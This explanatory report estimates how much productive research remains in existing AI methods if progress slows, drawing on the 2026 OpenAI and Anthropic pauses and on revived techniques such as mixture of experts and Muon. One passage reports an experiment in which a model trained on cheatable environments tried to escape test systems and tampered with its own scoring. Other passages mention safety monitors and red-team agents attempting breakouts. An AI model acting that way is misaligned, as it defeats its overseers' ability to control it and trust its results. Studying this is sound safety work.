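# How much productive research remains in existing methods when AI progress slows

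## Defining the slowdown and what counts as remaining research

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes broadly from developers using more computing power and researchers finding better ways to use it. Both have advanced together for more than a decade, so it is hard to tell how much progress either would produce alone. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, or if developers stopped training larger models for a while, research on methods could continue. Researchers could return to published ideas that nobody tried properly, tune old techniques more carefully, combine them, and get more out of existing models. How much they would find, and how quickly, matters for forecasts of AI and equally for proposals to slow it down, since a limit on computing power delays progress less if the methods can still be improved a lot.

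"Existing methods" covers techniques that researchers have published or developers already use, along with retuned versions and new combinations of them, but not fundamentally new ideas. The boundary is blurry because almost every new design recombines older parts, and moving it makes an estimate larger or smaller. Anyone giving an estimate therefore has to define the boundary first.

### Computing power and the value of a better method

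A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, usually the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference.

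Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

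Experimental compute is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. It covers small trial runs, side-by-side comparisons and evaluations. Experiments mostly run on the same chips as training and serving, so a developer can move capacity between them. The distinction is less clear for very large training runs, because each is also an experiment at a size that no small trial can reproduce.

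Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. The usual way to put a size on it is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the benefit of the improvement. Write L_old(C) for the loss (the model's average error in predicting text, where lower is better) that the old method reaches with compute C, and L_new(C) for the loss under the new method. The gain g is then the number that satisfies

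L_new(C) = L_old(g × C).

Suppose the old method reaches a certain loss with the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP above, and a new one reaches the same loss with 1.5 × 10²³, a compute gain of about 4x. The developer can save the difference, or use the full 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP on the new method to get a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. The second option assumes that the gain is the same at both scales. This is often false, and the estimate then needs a separate correction.

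Gains from independent improvements multiply, so a 4x method and a 1.5x method together give 6x. Counting in doublings is convenient because doublings add (2 + 0.58 = 2.58). But independence is a strong assumption. If two filters for training data each give 1.5x by removing the same duplicated text, using both gives little more than 1.5x, not 2.25x. Multiplying the headline gains of a hundred papers would therefore greatly overstate their combined gain.

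The measure has other weaknesses. Two models with equal loss can differ at programming or arithmetic, so the gain depends on which kind of performance is held equal. A method can also save compute in training but use more for every later answer, and the formula above leaves out that increase.

### Stock and rate

The remaining stock is the total improvement still obtainable from existing methods under stated limits, such as a given set of chips, body of data and target. The rate of discovery is how fast researchers find those improvements, given the people, automated agents and experimental compute they have. The rate can easily be low even when the remaining stock is large.

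In an invented case where the stock is 64x, or six doublings, researchers who find one doubling a year have six years of work left. At half a doubling a year, a factor of about 1.4, they have twelve. An outsider who sees only that the yearly factor has fallen from 2 to 1.4 cannot tell whether little is left or whether researchers lack the people and chips to find what remains. The two diagnoses lead to very different forecasts, because more chips would restore the pace in a field that is short of chips but would do much less in one that has nearly used up its ideas. Fast progress is ambiguous in the same way, since a rush of findings can come from a large stock or from quickly emptying a small one.

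A constant yearly rate is a simplification. Easier discoveries tend to come first, so projecting the pace of research when inputs stay flat requires an equation in which discoveries get harder to make.

### Capability, cost and safety

Researchers can aim for greater capability, lower cost, or safety and understanding. Compute-equivalent gain measures progress on the first two reasonably well, because a saving in compute can go towards either a better model or a cheaper one. It does not measure progress in understanding how a model behaves.

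An experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a fair example of that kind of finding. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's real RL environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The resulting model tried to break out of simulated test systems and tampered with its own scoring, both to a greater degree than Anthropic's released models. The experiment used only existing ingredients, and it produced knowledge about where bad behaviour comes from, which can't be measured as a compute-equivalent gain.

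Still, the aims overlap. OpenAI now runs automatic monitors over its most capable models, and it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that they use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor, though the share varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a fixed budget of 100 units leaves about 83 for the work itself and 17 for monitoring. If researchers halved the compute that monitoring needs, about 91 units would go to the work, a rise of 9%. That result would count as both safety and efficiency research, and it would also free compute for experiments.

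Anyone estimating how much research remains has to specify which of these aims they are counting, because a slowdown can affect them very unevenly. When OpenAI moved its paused research to more secure systems in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work first (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend). Capability research could slow in such a period while safety research speeds up.

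### Four kinds of slowdown

"AI progress slows" can describe at least four situations, which leave researchers with different resources.

| Slowdown | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stays level | Growth in the total supply of computing power | Training, experiments and service to users, at their present combined size |
| Experimental compute falls | Part of the trial runs and evaluations | Final training runs, service to users, theory, cheap tests |
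| Developers pause frontier training | New training of the most capable models | Use of older models, and research on them and on small models |
| Scaling continues but returns fade | The improvement that developers expected from each increase in compute | Larger runs, and growing budgets for experiments |

Level compute limits research less than the term suggests. A laboratory with a constant supply still gets the same amount of compute every year, and its record of past experiments keeps growing. It may even do more research than before. If final training runs no longer have to get bigger, the laboratory can raise the share of its chips used for experiments from, say, 30% to 60%, doubling experimental compute without changing the total.

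A cut in experimental compute directly slows discovery but doesn't change how much productive research remains. With half the compute, researchers can run half as many trials of the same size or the same number at half the size, though smaller trials are a less reliable guide to what happens in a large model.

When developers pause frontier training, researchers can no longer test methods at full scale, but they can still do a great deal of other work. They can give existing models better tools and instructions, train them further where the pause allows it, make them cheaper to run, and study their inner workings. How much the pause slows research depends heavily on whether it also covers inference on the best models, since researchers increasingly use those models to write code and run experiments.

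Fading returns need a more careful definition, because returns to scale diminish even when everything goes to plan. A standard way to describe training is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left. That is ordinary scaling. Returns fade in the stronger sense if results fall short of this curve, for instance because α drops to 0.025 and a tenfold increase now brings less than 6%.

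When the scaling curve flattens, a method's compute-equivalent gain rises even if the method hasn't changed. Suppose a new method lowers the removable loss by 11%. On the original curve, achieving the same reduction by scaling takes 10x compute, so the method's gain is 10x. On the flatter curve it takes 100x, so the gain is 100x. Better methods do become more valuable relative to compute when scaling weakens, but part of the rise only reflects that additional compute now improves performance less. Estimates of the gain when returns to compute are diminishing should therefore also give the change in performance.

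### The pauses of 2026

Real slowdowns combine these cases. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training over security and safety concerns, and their own accounts are detailed enough to show what continued.

In July, OpenAI first suspended inference with its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI used them to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, still had to wait for the move to more secure systems.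 The company spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In mid-August, OpenAI's large training run was on hold while small runs went ahead. The large run restarted on 28 August, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. Within a month, OpenAI went from something close to a frontier pause to a cut in experimental compute, and a headline about "pausing training" would fit both.

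The September pause was wider. OpenAI first stopped one training run after a failure of its network restrictions on 20 September. It then suspended "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in words that IANS quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. That wording excludes less capable models and leaves open whether tool-free training of the top models also stopped. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later restarted RL training and internal inference of its frontier models, which suggests that service to customers had continued throughout. OpenAI also continued security work during the pause, having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and repairing the weaknesses they found.

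OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not resume the run that had set off the pause. For the other runs, it built a large indexed collection of stored web pages to replace the live web, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Such isolation may slow research well after a pause has ended. InfoCom cites an OpenAI security engineer who said that training draws on many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, went further and argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them. If he is even partly right, isolation slows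 discovery even when compute stays the same. As late as 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was still pacing development, that it was holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new requirements slowed its releases.

Anthropic's measures were narrower. After incidents of its own came to light in July, it suspended external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended internal ones too. For several weeks it paused only the higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models. Most RL was running again by 31 August. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until an updated automatic monitor was ready. Anthropic gave no date for either. In the autumn it began to limit its newest models' access to the open internet, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction, according to InfoCom.

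Anthropic had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That effort began in early April, before the response to July, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer. Researchers rotated out of pretraining and RL as well, and product teams stopped work on most new features. This doesn't quite fit any of the four slowdowns, because Anthropic took people away from research but mentioned no cut in compute. Around the same time, it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from exploitable scoring to tasks that did not work. Repairs like these, made while Anthropic had deliberately stopped adding anything new, probably help capability as well as safety, since a model can learn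 little from a broken task.

These episodes are too short to serve as natural experiments on how productive research stays during a slowdown. If algorithmic progress normally doubles the value of compute once a year (a round figure chosen for the arithmetic), then even a complete stop for 11 days would leave that value lower by a factor of only 2^(11/365), or about 2%. No available measure of algorithmic progress could detect a change of that size. The evidence also comes from the companies' descriptions of their own conduct, and neither has published a count of what its researchers found while the large runs were paused.

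### A ten-year slowdown, and the difference between research and products

Some proposed slowdowns would last long enough for the remaining stock of research to matter a great deal. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the governments of the United States and China act to delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this but does not claim to predict it. The delay would come from slowing the research timeline, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

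Targeting research makes sense because a limit on training compute alone might not last the decade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence needs the equivalent of 100 times the compute of today's largest runs, and that governments freeze the size of those runs. If better methods make compute 3 times as effective each year, researchers close the gap in ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years. For the freeze to hold for ten years, methods can improve by no more than a factor of 100^(1/10) ≈ 1.58 a year. But if the total stock of improvement left in existing methods is only 20x, those methods never close the gap, however quickly researchers work through them. A planner would want to know both the stock and the rate of improvement before relying on a compute limit.

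The same stock could also benefit people who live through the delay by supplying improvements. It is reasonable to expect years of innovation from existing systems in such a decade, but "innovation" can mean new research results, new products that companies build on results they already have, or the slow spread of those products through offices, hospitals and schools. Only the new research results draw on the remaining stock. A hospital that starts using a two-year-old model to draft letters may gain a lot without any algorithmic progress.

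The 2026 episodes include both kinds of delay. Anthropic's product teams postponed products when they stopped building features, and the researchers who left pretraining and RL postponed research. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. Wider access later would count as adoption because those abilities already existed. A workable test is whether anyone could have obtained the same performance at the same cost before. If so, the change is adoption, even if it makes a great deal of money. A new way of prompting a model that lets it solve problems it used to fail is research, even if someone building a product discovers it.

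Testing a published technique that nobody uses counts as remaining research if the technique has not been shown to work under current conditions. A gain reported on a small model with an old training recipe does not establish a gain on a current model, and somebody has to use compute on experiments to find out. Copying a technique that has already worked under the same conditions is adoption, and it does not count unless the estimate concerns a single laboratory that has never had access to the technique.

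## Examining techniques that were neglected and later revived

Several techniques that now help to train leading AI models were published years before they were widely used. If such cases are common, old papers probably contain more useful techniques, and researchers could go on finding them after computing power stopped growing. But a long gap between publication and use doesn't show that anyone overlooked a good idea, because the computers of the time may not have been able to run it at a useful scale.

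To judge a revival, a researcher can start with the year someone first stated the idea clearly and the year many developers started to use it. The next step is to list what changed in between, such as chips, data, settings, supporting inventions or the number of people interested. The researcher can then ask whether the idea would have been useful earlier, with what was available at the time. The answer is a guess about events that never happened, but dating the last missing ingredient makes it more disciplined. If an idea from 1990 needed a chip that came out in 2010, and developers adopted it in 2014, it was neglected only for those last four years, because it could not have worked before the chip existed.

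Neglected ideas can still be revived during a slowdown because they only need someone to try them properly. Ideas that came too early may have to wait, since they become useful when conditions change, and some of those conditions stop changing in a slowdown.

### Mixture of experts (1991, revived 2017)

In an ordinary neural network, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts replaces part of the network with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that decides which of them handle a given token. If x stands for the numbers that represent the token and E_i(x) for the output of expert i, the layer computes

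y = g_1(x) × E_1(x) + g_2(x) × E_2(x) + … + g_n(x) × E_n(x),

where the g_i are weights from the router. In the modern version the router sets all but a few weights to zero, and the computer skips those experts entirely. The model can then hold far more parameters without more arithmetic per token.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) includes a typical example, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, trained on 3 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training it takes about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. A model that used all 30 billion parameters for every token would need ten times as much, but it would probably also perform better, so the compute-equivalent gain is smaller than 10x.

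Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) and tested them on a small vowel-recognition task. They wanted the experts to specialise, so that learning one kind of example would not disturb what the network had learned about another. Every expert processed every training example, so adding experts added computation. Sparse routing, which Noam Shazeer and colleagues scaled up in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), reduced computation by using only a few experts per token. They placed layers with up to thousands of experts inside language models and reached 137 billion parameters. Without correction, the router sent nearly all tokens to a few experts, which improved with the extra training and then received even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues addressed this by adding a penalty for uneven loads.

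Shazeer and colleagues explained why earlier attempts to skip parts of a network had produced disappointing results. Graphics chips do arithmetic quickly but handle branching badly. Dividing a batch of examples among many experts leaves each with too few to process efficiently. The earlier experiments had also used datasets of at most 600,000 images, too few to train a much larger model well. Researchers in 1991 could have done very little about these problems.

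For most of those 26 years, researchers lacked the data and hardware to use mixtures of experts at large scale, though they used them for smaller statistical problems throughout the 1990s and 2000s. Large text collections and clusters of graphics chips were available by about 2013, when David Eigen and colleagues experimented with stacked layers of experts in small networks. Counting from then, the idea was neglected for at most four years.

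Adoption of mixture-of-experts models was also slow after 2017. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer attributed this to complexity, the overhead of moving data between chips, and unstable training. They sent each token to a single expert and reported pretraining up to 7x faster on the same computing resources. This large gain came from a technique already in print, but engineers had spent those four years fixing its known faults, so it had not been neglected.

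### Diffusion models (2015, revived 2020)

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise. Training takes a real image x_0, draws random noise ε, and mixes them:

x_t = √a_t × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × ε.

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases. At a_t = 0.25, for example, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87. The network receives the mixture and the step number and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

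*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2015) introduced the basic method behind diffusion models. Few people used it until *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce images as good as those of the leading alternatives. Ho, Jain and Abbeel used a better network, had it predict the noise directly, and simplified the training loss.

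Ho and colleagues simplified the loss by dropping the theoretical weighting of each noise level in training. This reduced their Fréchet inception distance on small images from about 13.5 to 3.2. (This score compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.) Anyone who knew to try this change could have made it in 2015 without extra compute.

Hardware was probably not the obstacle. Ho and colleagues reported 10.6 hours of training for the small-image model on a Google device with a peak speed of about 420 trillion operations per second, so training used at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A top graphics card of 2015 had a peak speed of about 6.6 trillion operations per second. If both machines ran at a similar fraction of their peak, one card would have needed four weeks and eight cards three and a half days, which a decent university laboratory could have afforded.

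Some parts of the 2020 diffusion network did not exist in 2015, including a normalization method from 2018 and the use of attention layers in image generators. It is unclear how much of the gain would have survived without them, though training with the 2020 loss and only the components available in 2015 could settle this. Without that test, two to five years of neglect seems a fair estimate, which makes diffusion a much better example of neglect than mixture of experts. The revival still needed a new insight, because Ho and colleagues drew on a link to separate work by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon (2019), who had reached a similar procedure by another route. This makes it a borderline case of research on existing methods.

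### Spectral descent (2015) and Muon (2024)

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters based on its errors in training. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately, while spectral descent treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object.

Any update matrix G has a decomposition

G = U × Σ × Vᵀ,

where U and V contain sets of mutually perpendicular directions and Σ contains the strength of the update in each, its singular values. Orthogonalizing the matrix means replacing every strength with 1, which leaves U × Vᵀ. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary step moves the model a hundred times as far in the strongest direction as in the weakest. After orthogonalization it moves equally far in all three. In real training a few directions tend to dominate, and the hope is that weak but useful ones then get their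 share.

David Carlson and colleagues proposed this in 2015, first for an early kind of generative network and then for ordinary ones. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) credits them with the first proposal of spectral descent for training neural networks. They computed the decomposition directly or with a randomized approximation. Keller Jordan's Muon, from October 2024, first forms a running total of recent gradients (the momentum) and then orthogonalizes it through repeated matrix multiplication, a procedure with the name Newton–Schulz iteration. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, give a simple version, which applies

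f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³

to every singular value at once. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Muon uses a faster polynomial with a fifth power, stops after five rounds, and tolerates values anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3.

Without this fast procedure, orthogonalization could slow training down. Suppose orthogonalization cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 1.3. If a slow method makes each step take 50% longer, the net speedup is 1.3 / 1.5 ≈ 0.87, so training takes longer overall. With 1% overhead, the net speedup is about 1.29. Muon adds at most T × m / B of the arithmetic in a normal step, where T is the number of rounds, m the width of the model and B the number of tokens per batch. With 5 rounds, 16 million tokens per batch and a model as wide as Meta's Llama 405B, that is 5 × 16,384 / 16,000,000, or 0.5%.

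Jordan probably rediscovered the core of the method through Shampoo and learned of the 2015 work, its earliest precursor, later. He credits Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who sent him their paper, with recommending Newton–Schulz iteration. The recommendation appears in an appendix about Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer that reduces to spectral descent when its memory of past gradients is removed. Jordan added a discussion of Carlson's papers only in 2025, months after releasing Muon. The revised edition of Bernstein and Newhouse's paper cites Carlson several times, including in that appendix, but Jordan may have received an earlier version. Bernstein and Newhouse likewise learned only after posting their paper that the iteration dates from 1970 and 1971.

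Jordan found that momentum had to come before orthogonalization for the best results. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had tried the opposite order in 2022, and a well-tuned standard optimizer beat their method in their own best experiment. Between 2015 and 2024, chips became very fast at low-precision matrix multiplication, and language models became stacks of large matrices. Fast matrix hardware and Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, both arrived around 2017, so someone could have assembled Muon roughly six or seven years earlier. "Neglected" seems the right label, although researchers were studying Shampoo, a relative that needs more computation, for most of that time.

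Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, scaled up Muon. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report that its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens, because some parameters kept growing. They fixed this with weight decay, an old technique that pulls parameters towards zero at every step, and also rescaled each update to match the typical size of AdamW's. With both changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the training FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9x.

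Independent measurements of the speedup were lower. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care and measured how many tokens each needed to reach a given loss. The best alternatives, Muon among them, were up to 1.4x faster than AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1x faster at 1.2 billion. Muon also fell behind two related optimizers when the models were trained on eight times the usual amount of data, which Liu and colleagues had not tested. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes that the speedup shrinks as models grow. It reports a steady gain of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when settings are adjusted correctly for model width.

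The published estimates of Muon's value, 1.1x, 1.4x and 1.9x, equal 0.14, 0.49 and 0.94 doublings of compute. The highest is nearly seven times the lowest on this scale, which is the one that matters for adding up the gains left in existing methods. The lower estimates come from studies that tuned AdamW more carefully, so 1.4x is more believable than 2x for models of that size. For larger models, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW at 30 and 72 billion parameters, and that its advantage grew with batch size.

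Developers have adopted Muon at full scale. Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, also lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon. PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks, now includes it. This adoption is good evidence that Muon works in large models. It is poor evidence of how much Muon saves, because developers don't train a trillion-parameter model twice to compare optimizers.

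The method's success is better established than the explanation for it. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) argues that random or even inverted singular values work just as well as equal ones. If that is right, Carlson's idea and Muon both work for a reason other than the one used to justify them, and a researcher searching old papers for correct theories could have passed over Carlson's.

### Searching for sleeping beauties

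Three hand-picked cases give no idea of how common revivals are. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has a way to look for them systematically. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that collects few citations for years and then many. Qing Ke and colleagues, in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), gave the pattern a score, the beauty coefficient B. Let c(t) be the citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and t_m the year with the most. Draw a straight line ℓ(t) from the first year's count to the peak. Then

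B = sum, from t = 0 to t_m, of [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)).

The score is high when citations stay far below the line for a long time, and 0 when they rise steadily along it. A paper with yearly counts of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 51 has a line running through 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51, so B = 0 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 0 = 100. With counts of 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, the gaps are the same but each is divided by 10, so B is only 10. A technique like mixture of experts, which kept a small but steady following, would score low for this reason.

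Ke and colleagues applied the formula to more than 22 million papers and found no sharp boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a basic tool for simplifying data, ranked among the most extreme cases. Long delays do happen, but B measures when other people cited a paper, which only loosely indicates when its idea could first have helped. Citations would also date Muon's revival of earlier work too late, because Muon was already in use before Jordan cited Carlson. The most serious problem for estimating how much research remains is that a useful paper that is still neglected has no citation peak, so B can't distinguish it from a bad one.

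The closest recent measurement in machine learning uses poor reviews, rather than slow citation, as the sign of neglect. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) examined 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference whose reviews are public, from 2017 to 2025. For each paper, he compared the work it built on with the work that later built on it, and treated a large difference as a sign that the paper had redirected research. Of the papers in the top tenth on this measure, 1,119 had received weak or contested reviews, and ICLR had rejected 83.7% of those.

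That share is less striking than it sounds, because ICLR rejects roughly 70% of all submissions and Huang selected these papers partly for their bad reviews. The more informative result is that review scores had practically no correlation with later redirection of research (at most 0.005 in absolute value), which suggests that reviewers are poor at picking out ideas worth another look. But a rejected paper is not necessarily neglected, since it can spread online within months. The data also cover only nine years, which is too short to show a delay as long as that of mixture of experts. Huang also could not match 23% of the submissions to citation records. These were mostly rejected papers that had never gone online elsewhere, and any truly forgotten idea is likely to be among them.

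### Techniques that did not transfer

Any collection of revived techniques is subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. People write histories of old ideas that worked, but a researcher who spends a month on an old idea and gets nothing usually publishes nothing, so old papers seem to contain more useful ideas than they do.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, using the same training data and language tasks. Most produced no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mostly minor changes or had originated in the codebase the team was using. Mixture of experts also helped, though with many more parameters.

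Narang and colleagues mostly kept the settings that suited the original Transformer because they thought a good modification should work without special tuning. This probably hid some gains, since old methods can improve a lot when retuned. Wen and colleagues found that even closely related optimizers can need very different settings. But methods can fall short of their published claims even when tuned fairly. Wen and colleagues listed ten published optimizer claims, nine of which were for speedups of at least 2x over AdamW. In their own tests, which covered several of the same methods, no speedup exceeded 1.4x. A laboratory that used the published figures to plan for a slowdown would expect too much from existing methods.

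### The hardware lottery

Some ideas may have failed these tests because they did not suit the available computers. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Her main example is neural networks, which flourished only once researchers could train them on chips designed for video games. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog add in *The Missing Interdiscipline* that Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptron, an early neural network, as a physical machine because special hardware was then more efficient than a general-purpose computer. If that had stayed true, the field might have developed different methods.

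Muon benefited from some luck of this kind. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with it partly to training software that happened to store parameters in a convenient layout, which later releases dropped. Kimi's design also helped, because its many small experts kept most matrices small, and orthogonalizing small matrices takes little compute. One revived technique thus made the other practical, and a developer with a different architecture might have tried Muon in the same year and given up.

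There are good objections to Hooker's lottery thesis. For a developer with a fixed set of chips, running well on those chips is part of what makes a method good, and calling the outcome a lottery understates that. Mixture of experts fitted graphics chips poorly, but engineers made it work by rewriting the software around it. The thesis is also hard to test, because an idea that lost for lack of hardware looks the same as one that would have lost anyway. The same ideas could also have lost because researchers concentrated on others, whatever chips were available.

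How much productive research remains in neglected techniques depends on what the slowdown holds constant. If chips stay the same but programmers have time to write better software for them, ideas that were passed over because they lacked software become usable. An estimate that assumes fixed hardware should leave out ideas that need a new kind of chip.

### How many attempts lie behind each revival

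Nobody counted the attempts behind these three successes, so we don't know how often reviving an old idea works. If researchers made 30 serious attempts, one in ten worked, and a laboratory that tests 200 more ideas can expect about 20 successes. If they made 3,000, the same 200 tests have about a four in five chance of producing no successes. A researcher could estimate the true rate by choosing old papers at random, retesting the idea in each under present conditions and publishing every result.

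Even if we knew how often revived techniques succeed, we could not directly calculate the stock of productive research that remains, because many of these techniques are substitutes for each other. Muon, Shampoo and their relatives are all optimizers, and a training run generally needs only one for a given matrix. If five of them each gave a 1.4x gain, together they would still add about half a doubling, not the two and a half we would get by multiplying their gains.

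The sizes of past gains also need careful interpretation. Switch Transformers' best-case gain of 7x is 2.8 doublings, several times Muon's gain on any of the estimates above, but it depended on large clusters and huge collections of text built up over decades. Many ideas revived during a period of rapid growth had only just become practical. If chips and data stopped growing, fewer ideas that had been proposed too early would become useful each year, and researchers would depend more on finds like the simpler diffusion loss, which anyone could have tried from the start.

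## Retuning old methods on equal terms

Researchers can look for such finds by tuning an old method's settings as thoroughly as those of new methods usually are. The inventor of a new method may spend months tuning it, then compare it with an older method that uses settings copied from an earlier paper. Part of the new method's published lead then comes from the extra tuning, and researchers can measure how much by retuning the old method.

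### How the audit works

The researcher picks an old method and the successor that supposedly beat it, and gives both the same data, training compute and model size. Each method also gets the same tuning budget, say 500 trial runs, to find good values for settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). The researcher picks the best settings using validation data, which is kept apart from both training and the final test, and then repeats the winning runs with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The researcher looks at the test data only after these runs, and reports the gap between the methods before and after retuning.

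In terms of compute, the published lead splits into two factors:

published lead = retuning gain of the old method × lead on equal terms.

Suppose a paper reports that a new method needs half the compute of an old one, a lead of 2x. If retuning cuts the old method's compute by 30%, a gain of 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43x, the new method's lead falls to 2 / 1.43 = 1.4x. This assumes that the inventors had already tuned the new method well. If retuning also reduces the new method's compute, its lead grows by the same factor as that gain.

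The two factors have opposite implications for a forecast. The old method still had 1.43x of room for improvement, which suggests that other old methods have room too. But the new idea's gain fell from 2x to 1.4x, less than its inventors claimed, so a forecast that extrapolates from past claims should be lower.

### Language models in 2017

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier words. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared it with two designs from 2016 that had better published results: the recurrent highway network and a network that a search program had designed. They gave all three the same number of parameters and let an automatic tuner adjust six or seven settings for each. The table shows test perplexity on the Penn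 Treebank, a standard collection of text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Design, with 24 to 28 million parameters | Published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014), 69.0 (2016) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with different random seeds, the results typically varied by about 0.4, and they regarded a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The LSTM now leads both rivals by at least that much.

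Tuning explains only part of the improvement from 78.4. The 2014 model lacked two later inventions: sharing parameters between the network's input and output, and an improved form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. The 2016 model had both and reached 69.0. The gain from there is 10.7 points, about half the total, and it also reflects some changes to the network's layout.

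A second dataset, Wikitext-2, gives a cleaner measurement. A single-layer LSTM reached 76.3 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, which is how earlier papers had obtained their results, and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2. Both runs used the same method, so the 10.4-point difference comes from tuning alone.

Retuning improved the recurrent highway network by only 3.2 points on the Penn Treebank, probably because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, as Melis and colleagues suggest. On a third dataset, their retuned models did slightly worse than the network's published result because they trained for only about a tenth as long.

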